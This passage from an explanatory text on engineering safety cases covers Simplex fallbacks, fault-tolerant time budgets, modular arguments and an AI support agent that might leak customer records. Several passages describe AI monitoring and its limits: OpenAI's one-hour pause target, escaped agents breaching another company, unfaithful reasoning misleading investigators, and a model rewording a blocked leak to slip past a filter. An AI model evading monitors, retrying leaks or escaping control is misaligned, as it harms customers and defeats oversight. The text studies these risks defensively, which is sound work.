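The company can trace one leak to find what to fix today, but design reviewers need to know which kinds of failure keep happening. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by closely reading 150 records. Experts agreed well on the labels, scoring 0.88 on a scale similar to the one above. A language model then labelled 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

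MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | 32.3% |
| Task verification | Checking a result incompletely or wrongly | 23.5% |

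In a smaller set of 210 records, the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. The intake agent's guess belongs in the second category if the agent should have asked for clarification, and the approver's mistake belongs in the third.

These shares describe the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to other agents and found that ignored advice was much more common on programming tasks than in a customer-service benchmark. The types of failure that can occur also depend on the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that work for different people and keep their information private. These agents can't lose a shared conversation history, but one may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

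MAST also omits some types of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) has 65 types, and 63% of the failures it draws from GitHub belong to types that MAST lacks. However, MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

Assigning a failure to a category also does not establish that it caused the bad outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Cemri and colleagues found verification failures in many successful runs as well.

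### Using attribution in a safety case

During development, attribution can help the company decide where to look first. Suppose the intake agent causes 60 of 100 failed test runs, and the writing agent and the approver cause 20 each. If a method is right two thirds of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it will attribute about 47 failures to the intake agent and about 27 to each of the others, so the intake agent still stands out as the weakest component. But if every wrong attribution is to the approver, the method will attribute about 47 failures to the approver and only 40 to the intake agent.

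The company can treat the attribution as a suggestion. It can make the intake agent ask for an account number whenever a search returns two customers, then test the whole system again on similar requests. If leaks become rarer, the company can cite that test in its safety case, and the argument no longer depends on whether the attribution was accurate.

Most of these benchmarks also define failure as not completing the task, so they would miss an agent that answers a customer's question perfectly but leaks a record in the same message. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) comes closer to the company's problem, with 1,351 runs and labels that identify the source of unsafe actions.

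Attribution is still not a reliable protection while the system is running. ReCast ranks the steps only after reading the complete run, and *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the evaluation in *Who&When Pro* starts from a run already known to have failed. A live monitor must also let successful runs continue. In the trial by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, so a monitor that stopped the agent whenever they did would block most of the company's ordinary work. Restarting runs gives better evidence, but it took an average of 331 restarts for each failure, and by then the stranger's statement would already be in Mr Meyer's inbox.

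## Acting on a detected fault in time

Detecting a fault protects people only if the system responds before the fault causes harm. In the Apollo trial, the car hit a deer despite more than seven seconds' warning.

ISO 26262 treats this as a time budget. The fault-tolerant time interval runs from the moment a fault occurs to the hazardous event it could cause. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, the system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval:

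detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The reaction time includes deciding what to do.

### A pedestrian at 30 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) and a pedestrian standing in its lane first becomes visible 30 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 15²/(2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop. It covers the other 14 metres in about 0.93 seconds, so every step before the brakes act must be finished within that time.

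Suppose the camera misses her, the lidar detects her, and the car compares its detectors every 0.3 seconds, as in the Apollo trial. At worst, she comes into view just after one comparison, so 0.3 seconds pass before the next. If processing and brake response take another 0.3 seconds, the car stops with about a third of a second to spare.

If the brakes act after one second instead, the car hits her at about 4 metres per second. If the engineers add a one-second wait like the one in Uber's software to the original 0.6 seconds, the car hits her at about 12 metres per second. Driving more slowly gains a lot of time. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 7 metres to stop, which leaves about 2.3 seconds before the brakes must act, instead of 0.93.

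Spreading a function over many components leaves less time to act on a fault, because each component adds a delay. Moving the work to one central computer reduces the delay but creates a single point of failure. A component can also stop sending data. If the braking program runs only when both lidar and radar data arrive, it may never run after either sensor fails. *Maxwait* (2026) describes using a timer to start the braking program, so that the program detects missing data within a known time and can continue with the lidar alone.

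In the records example, the company can choose how long the interval is, because a mail server can hold each reply for as long as the filter and the approver need.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, backs up a complex controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. A decision module determines which one controls the system. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

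The decision module has to switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The engineers therefore need to find the set of states from which the fallback can always avoid a collision. If d is the distance to a stationary obstacle, v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration, this set contains every state in which:

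d ≥ v²/2a

Before accepting a command from the complex controller, the decision module predicts the car's state one step later. If that state is in the set, the module accepts the command. Otherwise it switches to the fallback, which brakes.

Suppose the planner keeps commanding 15 metres per second, the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes respond immediately. At 18 metres from the pedestrian, one more step leaves 16.5 metres, which is still enough to stop, so the module accepts the command. At 16.5 metres, another step would leave only 15, so the module brakes, and the car stops about 0.4 metres short of her. A real car would need a larger margin for brake delay and measurement errors.

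Braking from any state in the set keeps the car in the set, and the module never accepts a command that would take it out. The car therefore stays safe whatever the planner does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof gets no harder as the complex controller grows. But the guarantee can fail if the real car behaves differently from the model, for instance on an icy road. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the decision module and the fallback must both run correctly in every control cycle.

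The set can be very difficult to calculate in advance for more complicated systems. The decision module can instead simulate the fallback's path from the predicted state, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations can become less accurate. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives a switching rule for each component from its contract, which avoids analysing the whole system at once.

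The fallback doesn't always have to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system is running. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last one that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally producing unsafe commands.

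Engineers also have to decide when the complex controller may take over again. If it returns as soon as the car is back in the set, the car may switch rapidly between braking and accelerating. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to stabilise under the fallback first. In other systems, a person has to approve the return.

### A fallback that depends on perception

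This calculation assumes that the car knows how far away the pedestrian is. If every detector misses her, the decision module has no reason to brake. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, therefore extended the architecture to obstacle detection. Their safety layer detects obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

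y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.2 metres, the guarantee would cover a child 1.2 metres tall up to 50 metres away, but a person lying in the road, 0.3 metres high, only up to 5 metres away. To be sure of stopping within those 5 metres, a car braking at 7 m/s² could travel at no more than about 8 metres per second, even if its brakes responded immediately.

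Perception Simplex can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for something harmless beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the lane boundaries detected by the learned layer. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. If the learned layer misses an obstacle, the safety layer can also send it the obstacle's location and request a new plan, and it brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe.

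Safety engineers usually keep learned outputs out of a safety layer because a fault in the output could spread to the layer. Bansal and colleagues map which functions depend on which others in a graph, and let the safety layer use a learned function only if no path connects it to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection qualifies, but image processing that feeds the obstacle detector doesn't, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer that backs it up.

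If only the obstacle detector fails, Synergistic Simplex gives the same guarantee as Perception Simplex. The difference appears when lane detection fails too. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault spreads to the safety layer. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the results are:

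| Design | Probability of an unsafe plan when both functions fail | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned layer alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from the guarantees of both designs and compare relying on lane detection to relying on working brakes. The comparison is weak, because engineers can test and analyse brakes in ways that don't work for a neural network. The two functions may also fail together more often than the word "independent" suggests. They use the same sensor data, and in the main experiment both came from the same driving model, so low sun could affect both at once. A safety case would need a measurement of how often they fail together.

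The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road, so it can't support the whole claim in the vehicle example.

Bansal and colleagues tested each design ten times in each of two simulated situations. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned layer alone always collided, while both Simplex designs always stopped. With an undetected obstacle in a neighbouring lane, none of the designs collided. Perception Simplex completed the route once and Synergistic Simplex seven times.

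These results show that lane information can prevent a lot of unnecessary braking. They are much weaker evidence of safety, because ten runs without a collision only show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 26%. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions. The lidar also took only two measurements a second, so it could take up to half a second to detect a new obstacle, which is more than half the time available in the case of the pedestrian at 30 metres.

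Requests for a new plan were tested in a different simulator because the driving model in the main experiment couldn't accept them. In that simulator, the car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of communication together.

### Arguing for the guard, the sensor and the recovery

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) take a stricter position on learned components in a set of safety case templates for autonomous systems. Their argument has three main claims: the learned sensor performs as required, the guards detect when the system may leave its permitted operating range, and the recovery action brings it back. A further claim has to explain why the three together deliver the safety property. The templates include three kinds of guard:

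| Guard | What it checks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Whether conditions suit the learned component | Poor light for a camera |
| Health | Whether the learned component is under stress | A label that changes after tiny changes to the image |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within known limits | A speed too high for the weather |

Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because a guard needs stronger evidence than the sensor it checks. A learned guard may be impossible to verify and may fail on the same cases as the sensor. They therefore doubt that a confidence score from the sensor's own neural network is different enough to be the only check. If Synergistic Simplex uses learned lane boundaries, the safety case has to include evidence for lane detection as part of the guard.

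The templates also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. One is that a guard sometimes takes too long. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a plausible claim that a learned sensor identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. Even if missing the other 20% were acceptable, this wouldn't help the car that has only 0.93 seconds before it must brake.

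### When stopping isn't safe

A system that can respond to a fault by moving to a safe state is fail-safe. A system with no safe state needs to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working despite the fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that authors disagree about what "fail-operational" means. Some require full performance, while others require only enough to reach a safe state. An integrator who buys a "fail-operational" steering system therefore has to ask whether the car could finish its journey after a fault or only pull over. Some authors use "fail-degraded" for a system that continues with reduced performance.

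Stolte and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who argued that a safe state belongs to the thing a computer controls, not to the computer. A steering computer can switch itself off safely only if the car is safe without it. The same distinction applies to the records example:

| System | What happens if the controller stops | Possible fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car on a motorway | The car may drift, or stop in front of traffic | Slow down and pull over |
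| Fixed-wing aircraft | The aircraft can't stop in the air | Circle in clear airspace |
| Spacecraft near another | The two may drift together | Enter an orbit that keeps them apart |
| Support agent before it sends a reply | The reply waits | Pass the request to staff |
| Support agent after it sends a record | The recipient still has the record | Limit further leaks and warn the customer |

If the agent shared the record through a link, the company also has to disable the link, which keeps working after the agent stops.

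Hobbs and colleagues describe a fallback that worked in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor told him three times by radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system uses the same simple manoeuvre for every dive, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots could understand it.

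### An hour to pause a model

Time budgets for AI agents can be much longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the company's aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

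Detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored model, though this varies widely between workloads.

Acting within an hour can interrupt a slow attack like the one by OpenAI's escaped agents, which took more than 30 hours to breach another company. But an hour is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database or e-mailing a password. If the support agent looked up 200 accounts a minute, it could read 12,000 in an hour. Preventing such harms requires permissions that block the action, or a check that finishes before the action takes effect.

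The hour also starts only when the monitoring flags the activity. If the detectors miss an escape for a day, OpenAI can meet both targets and still respond a day late. The stop itself takes 35 seconds, so almost all of the hour is spent raising the alert and deciding what to do. OpenAI could save up to half an hour by pausing first and investigating afterwards, but every false alarm would then interrupt the work.

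The investigation can also reach the wrong conclusion. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. A team that relied on innocent-sounding reasoning might dismiss a real alert. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company designs its training to reduce this risk.

### The cost of false alarms

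Waiting for a second sign of trouble reduces false alarms, but it uses time. In the noisy-OR example, a comparison between two working detectors failed about 4% of the time. A car that makes one every 0.3 seconds makes 12,000 an hour. If false alarms were independent, requiring several failures in a row would have this effect:

| Failures required | False alarms per hour | Longest wait | Time left from 0.93 seconds |
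| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 475 | 0.3 s | 0.63 s |
| 2 | 19 | 0.6 s | 0.33 s |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 s | 0.03 s |

Processing and brake response take 0.3 seconds, so the car can wait for two failures but not three. Nineteen unnecessary emergency stops an hour would be intolerable and dangerous to the traffic behind. The real number could be higher, because whatever caused one false alarm may still be there 0.3 seconds later. The engineers therefore need a better test, a lower speed or a milder first response, such as releasing the throttle after one failure and braking hard after two.

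In the records example, suppose the agent attempts one leak in 1,000 tasks, and the activity monitor raises an alarm on 99% of leak attempts and 1% of harmless tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, staff would receive about 11 alarms, ten of them false. If each took half an hour to investigate, staff would spend more than five hours a day on alarms and might start dismissing them without looking.

People may also switch the protection off. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that pilots would probably disable it after a single unnecessary pull-up. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

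In 1995, researchers set out to define interference by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that pilots wouldn't find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system therefore has about 1.5 seconds to act.

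## Assembling the argument from component arguments

The company in the records example has tested its permissions, tried the filter and the approver on the same planted leaks, and measured how quickly it can suspend the agent. It still has to explain why these results together mean that customers' records stay private. It could do this with a modular safety case, which divides the argument into modules, often one per component, and records how the modules depend on one another.

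### Argument modules in aviation

Engineers developed modular safety cases for integrated modular avionics, in which many of an aircraft's functions run as applications on shared computers. An operator may later add an application or buy a computer from another vendor. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) explains that a conventional safety case covers one fixed configuration, so each change could require a new case. Arguing in advance that every possible configuration is safe would be far too expensive. Kelly therefore proposed building the safety case, like the avionics, from replaceable modules.

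Each module has an interface that lists the claims the module supports, the claims it needs other modules to support, and its evidence and context. Context means the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the operating temperature or the expected workload. The interface must include all of these conditions, even those that appear deep inside the argument. Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket to show the severe effects of reusing a component whose unstated assumptions don't fit the new system.

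When one module uses a claim that another module supports, Kelly calls the claim an "away goal". For example, the filter's module might use the claim that every outgoing message passes through the filter. The evidence for this claim concerns the mail server, so it belongs in the mail server's module, and the filter's module only refers to it.

To join two modules, an engineer matches the claims that one relies on with those the other supports, checks that their evidence and context are consistent, and confirms that every cross-reference points to something that exists. Checking consistency is the hard part. A conflict is obvious if one module is based on a temperature of 10 to 20°C and the other on 20 to 30°C. An engineer can much more easily miss a conflict if a calculation in one module treats two parts as independent but a system model in the other shows that they are connected.

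The engineer then records the match in a contract, so that anyone who replaces a module knows what the new one must provide. This contract connects two arguments, whereas the contracts used to divide the safety requirement describe how components behave. Kelly proposed recording these contracts in a table. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report that a group of aerospace companies found the table difficult to use on an aircraft system, partly because it had no place for the reasoning that connects the two claims. They replaced the table with a small argument module.

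In one example, an application's module relies on the claim that the computing platform prevents undesired communication between applications. The platform's module includes a claim about partitioning, which keeps applications in separate parts of the computer, but the argument for that claim covers only two partitions. The contract between the two modules has to state this limit and justify why the claim is still enough for the applications concerned.

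### The module about interactions

In Kelly's view, a safety argument for a whole system needs more than a set of arguments for its components. In his simplest example, a top module contains the claim that the system is safe and sets out what the other modules must show. Two of these cover applications A and B, and another covers the interactions between them. The module for A relies on the interaction module for the claim that B won't disturb A, and the module for B relies on it for the claim that A won't disturb B.

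This structure also limits the work that follows a change. If engineers rewrite application A but keep its contracts, they only have to revise A's module. If they also change how A communicates with B, they must revise the interaction module too. A change to how applications share memory can affect all four modules, because it can let applications interfere with each other in new ways. Bate and Kelly (2003) point out that modular arguments require a system that engineers have deliberately designed for properties such as independence.

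Kelly also describes unintended interactions that occur through intended connections, such as a broken computer flooding a shared data link. Something similar could happen in the records example if the filter tells the model why it has blocked a message, so that the model can correct an honest mistake. The model may then reword a leak and try again. If the filter misses one leak in 100 and each attempt is independent, a leak gets through within ten attempts about 10% of the time. The claim in the filter's module is still true for a single attempt, so the problem belongs in the interaction module. The company could solve it by passing the task to a person after the first refusal.

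Some properties are difficult to divide among modules. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) uses timing as an example. Giving each component a time budget keeps the modules separate but tends to overestimate the total delay. Testing the whole system avoids the overestimate but may break the modular structure. If a car has 0.93 seconds in which to start braking for a pedestrian, the estimated delay may exceed that limit even when the actual delay does not.

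### The records argument in full

Suppose the company still allows one leak per million tasks. Its earlier budget left no room for errors in the customer directory, so it divides the total again (the figures are illustrative):

| Route to a leak | Leaks allowed per million tasks |
| --- | --- |
| The model attempts a leak, and the filter and the approver both miss it | 0.5 |
| A wrong directory entry makes a stranger look like the customer | 0.25 |
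| Any route that the analysis has missed | 0.25 |

The full argument then has nine claims:

| Claim | Support |
| --- | --- |
| 1. When answering support e-mail, the agent discloses a record to someone with no right to see it in at most one task in a million | Claims 2 to 9 |
| 2. The model can open only the account that the directory links to the sender | Analysis of the permission rules, and attempts to open other accounts |
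| 3. The model attempts a leak in at most one task in 1,000 | 3,000 realistic tasks without an attempt |
| 4. The filter and the approver together miss at most one attempted leak in 2,000 | 6,000 planted leaks without a joint miss |
| 5. The activity monitor suspends the agent if it opens any other account | Drills in which testers loosen the permissions |
| 6. The other supporting claims are jointly sufficient for claim 1 | The calculation below, a fault tree, and trials of the assembled system |
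| 7. The components share no failure mode that the company hasn't addressed | The fault tree, a directory audit, and tests of the identity check |
| 8. The components' assumptions are compatible | A comparison of their contracts, and tests where one component hands work to another |
| 9. No unlisted path leads to a leak | Hazard analysis, a list of every outgoing connection, and attempts by testers to get data out |

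Different specialists can write claims 2 to 5. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) proposes a method that lets specialists build modules together without knowing contract-based design. Claims 6 to 9 are easy to leave out because they don't belong to any one component. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) explicitly includes the interfaces between modules in the assurance case, so someone has to be responsible for those interfaces too.

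Claim 6 is the step from the narrower claims to the top one. The SCSC working group calls such a step an "asserted inference" and recommends a separate confidence argument for the important ones. Here it starts with the calculation for the first route:

1/1,000 × 1/2,000 = 0.5 leaks per million tasks

This calculation is valid only if the planted leaks used to support claim 4 resemble the leaks the model attempts. Claim 3 also depends on claim 2, because the company tested the model with the permissions in place. The monitor therefore gets no credit in the calculation, but it can warn the company that the permissions have failed and that the model's test results may no longer apply.

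For claim 7, the company must handle wrong directory entries, which affect one message in 10,000. It can send a code to the phone number on the customer's contract before the agent replies. If 1,200 trials with wrong entries produce no leak, the company can be 95% confident that this check misses at most one stranger in 400. That gives at most 0.25 leaks per million tasks, provided the audit supports the one-in-10,000 figure. The company must also look for other shared causes of failure, such as a single server that runs both the filter and the approver's screen. If that server stops, the mail server should hold every message.

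Claim 8 matters when, for example, the filter reads only the body of a message because its designers assume that the approver opens the attachments. If the approver opens only flagged attachments, assuming that the filter has read them all, nobody reads the attachments even though both follow their procedures. Kelly allows two modules to support each other as long as the claims themselves don't form a circle, but these claims do. The SCSC working group adds that assumptions needn't be identical if combining them doesn't narrow what the whole case claims. If the filter works only in English and the agent also answers in Spanish, the company has to improve the filter or limit claim 1 to English.

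Claim 9 is the hardest to support. The table of claims concerns messages to customers, but records also leave the company whenever the agent sends a request to a model on a supplier's servers. If the supplier stores these requests, its staff may be able to read them. Trials can't show that the allowance of 0.25 is large enough, because they only cover paths that someone has thought of. The company can make the claim easier to check by blocking every outgoing connection except those to the mail server and the model supplier. Engineers can then examine these two connections closely, although they must still look for unexpected ways to use them.

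### Combining claims by rule

Companies that update AI systems every week may struggle to keep such an argument current by hand. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which stores safety claims in a form that software can check before each release. Each assertion has six parts. The filter's might look like this:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
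| Property | Filter miss rate |
| Description | Share of attempted leaks that the filter passes |
| Metric | Planted leaks passed, divided by planted leaks sent |
| Value | 0.01 |
| Evidence | A digital fingerprint of the tested filter, and a link to the test log |
| Context | English text in twelve file formats |

The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the filter, so the software can notice that the test result belongs to an older version.

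The framework has three kinds of rule for combining assertions. Propagation rules update an assertion when a component changes, aggregation rules combine assertions about several components, and dependency rules make one assertion conditional on others. A propagation rule sometimes has to replace the property being asserted. For example, a dataset may pass a yes-or-no check for personal information, but a model trained on it must be scored on how well it resists attacks that reveal its training data. The rule can require this score, but someone has to run the attacks to get it.

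Zhao's case study is a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it looks up documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The original 8,000 documents have an accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. A propagation rule takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This describes the collection of documents but not necessarily the answers. If half of the users' questions lead to the new documents, the documents behind the answers have an average accuracy of only 0.875.

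A dependency rule in the paper treats the system as truthful only if its data is accurate and its retriever finds the right documents. The deployment check treats these necessary conditions as sufficient, but the language model could receive a correct document and still give a wrong answer. The rule does not state that the two conditions are jointly sufficient, and the software cannot detect that this claim is missing.

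The example of an aggregation rule has a similar weakness. Zhao suggests assigning a voting group of models the robustness score of its weakest member, and calls this conservative. But suppose three models are each right on 60% of inputs, and whenever any of them is wrong, exactly two are. Two wrong models then outvote the third on 60% of inputs, so the group is right on only 40%. The group's accuracy can't be determined from the individual scores because it also depends on which inputs each model gets wrong.

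Later in the case study, after deployment, a sample of 1,000 answers shows that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, so the software alerts the engineers and restores the previous version. Zhao suggests that users had probably started asking about topics that the documents didn't cover well. The previous version might do no better on those topics, so an automatic response can follow its rule correctly without fixing the problem.

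Zhao presents the case study as a proof of concept and acknowledges that the framework works best with evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. For other judgements, he proposes signed statements from experts, which the software would require before a release. The company could use such a statement for claim 6, but the expert would still have to do the reasoning.

### Combining arguments while systems are running

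Some systems come together only while they are operating. For example, trucks from different manufacturers might form a convoy on a motorway, with each relying on braking signals from the one ahead. The manufacturers can't write a separate safety case for every possible convoy.

The European research project DEIS developed digital dependability identities, which are machine-readable descriptions of a component's safety claims, the conditions under which those claims hold, and the ways the component can fail. An identity can use the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard format for safety arguments. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) explains that developers can make parts of an argument public so that integrators can combine the argument packages for two systems into a new one.

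Suppose a truck's engineers have shown that it can safely follow at 15 metres if the truck ahead announces braking within a tenth of a second, and at 50 metres without any announcement (again, the figures are illustrative). When two trucks meet, software checks whether the lead truck's guarantee meets the following truck's condition and chooses the distance accordingly. In doing so, it selects a safety argument that the engineers prepared in advance.

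The match is only as reliable as the descriptions. If both trucks depend on the same satellite signal and neither identity lists that dependence, their claims can match perfectly while one fault affects both. An agent that connects to new tools during its work would have the same problem. It could refuse any tool that comes without a guarantee that it deletes customer data, but it couldn't tell from the guarantee whether the tool actually deletes the data.

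### Whether frontier AI needs a different kind of argument

Developers of the most capable AI models have also adopted the term "safety case". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that much of the research behind these AI safety cases departs from the practice it supposedly follows. Two influential papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, justify safety cases for AI partly on the grounds that industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the methods of those industries don't also carry over.

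Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that many of the proposed arguments start with a finished model and claim that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing dangerous. In aviation, by contrast, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They want a model's safety case to cover its whole life, including choices about training data, training methods and monitoring after release.

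Feakins and colleagues also find weaknesses in the arguments themselves. In one published template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Some of the research counts only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level.

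*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for using other forms of argument. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training, so they can't analyse all of them at the design stage. Tests often have no independently known right answer, so developers may have to argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. The model's behaviour can also change when someone adjusts it, gives it new tools or writes a different prompt.

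These are good reasons to give tests on finished models more weight than they have in aviation. A developer still has to explain why the tests are enough and record the earlier decisions that affected safety. Feakins and colleagues also accept new kinds of evidence, and their example argument combines research on AI with controls during development, deployment and later use. Its top claim is that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. A real safety case would also have to argue that the list of hazards is complete.

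Their objection to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining is less convincing. Kelly's method also divides the argument, and it works if someone records the connections between the modules. A developer could write a module on pretraining and state in it what is left for later safeguards to handle. The danger is that each stage has its own report and nobody argues that the reports are sufficient together.

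Distributed properties become more important as models improve. A developer making an inability argument claims that the model can't cause a certain harm even if it tries, so the developer doesn't need to show that filters and monitors would stop it. Once the model can cause the harm, the developer has to argue from the safeguards and how they work together. The company in the records example is in this position from the start, because an agent that couldn't read customer records would be useless.

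The Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, from Habli and colleagues, connects an argument about a model with the system and society in which people use it. Its top level is an ethics argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. An argument about the whole system supports the ethics argument, and arguments about the models support the system argument. The model arguments can concern general-purpose models, models for a specific purpose, or both. In the records example, the nine claims would mostly belong to the system argument, and the supplier's evidence about the language model would go below it.

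The ethics argument would add a question that the nine claims don't cover, which is whether some people bear the risk of the AI system but get no benefit from it. Habli and colleagues want to rule out such cases. The neighbour whose complaint the agent might reveal may never use the support service, which is a reason to deny the agent access to such complaints even if the average leak rate is acceptable.

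Lee and colleagues' templates are useful at a more detailed level. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, and provide patterns for common problems such as evaluating a system without a known right answer or handling a new model version. The company could use a comparative argument to justify its limit of one leak per million tasks, by measuring how often its staff sent records to the wrong person before it introduced the agent. A template can show the company that it needs to argue that its components are jointly sufficient, but the evidence has to come from the company's own system.

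Lee and colleagues also warn that a supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. If that happens in the records example, the 3,000 tasks that support claim 3 will have tested a model the company no longer uses.

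## Using an AI component supplied by another organisation

The company in the records example rents its agent's language model from a supplier. The supplier's engineers know how they trained and tested the model, but they don't know which accounts it will open or who will approve its replies. The company knows the accounts and the approvers but can't see how the model works.

Integrators of conventional parts face the same problem. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance on the standard IEC 61508, explains that the maker of a part does not directly know the system it will go into, and the integrator usually does not know the part's design in detail. The integrator therefore relies on what the maker discloses, which must be complete and suitable for the intended application.

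### How other industries handle supplied parts

Under IEC 61508, a supplier that claims its part complies with the standard provides a safety manual. IEC (2010) puts the extra requirements for software manuals in a normative annex, so suppliers have to follow them. A manual for a pressure sensor might state how often the sensor gets stuck at one reading and how often someone must test it. The integrator then has to show that the whole safety function meets its target with that failure rate, and that someone will carry out the tests.

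In the car industry, ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a safety-related part that isn't designed for a particular vehicle. The supplier records its assumptions about what a vehicle will need. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), these include assumptions about timing, interfaces and the protections elsewhere in the vehicle. The supplier also provides safety requirements, failure analyses, evidence that the part works under the assumed conditions, and a safety manual.

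*Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chipmaker Microchip, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption of use. Renesas, another chipmaker, explains that if an assumption doesn't fit the new vehicle, an impact analysis has to establish what the mismatch affects. Suppose a supplier developed a pedestrian detector for cameras mounted 1.4 metres above the road, and a manufacturer wants to use it in a lorry whose camera is at 2.5 metres. People look different from that height, so the manufacturer would have to test the detector again or move the camera.

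The railway standard EN 50129 uses safety application conditions, which state the assumptions under which the supplier's safety claim holds and what the integrator must do to rely on it. The integrator has to show that it meets each condition or pass the condition on to the railway's operator.

| Standard | What the supplier states | What the integrator must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | How the part can fail, and the limits on its use | The whole safety function meets its target within those limits |
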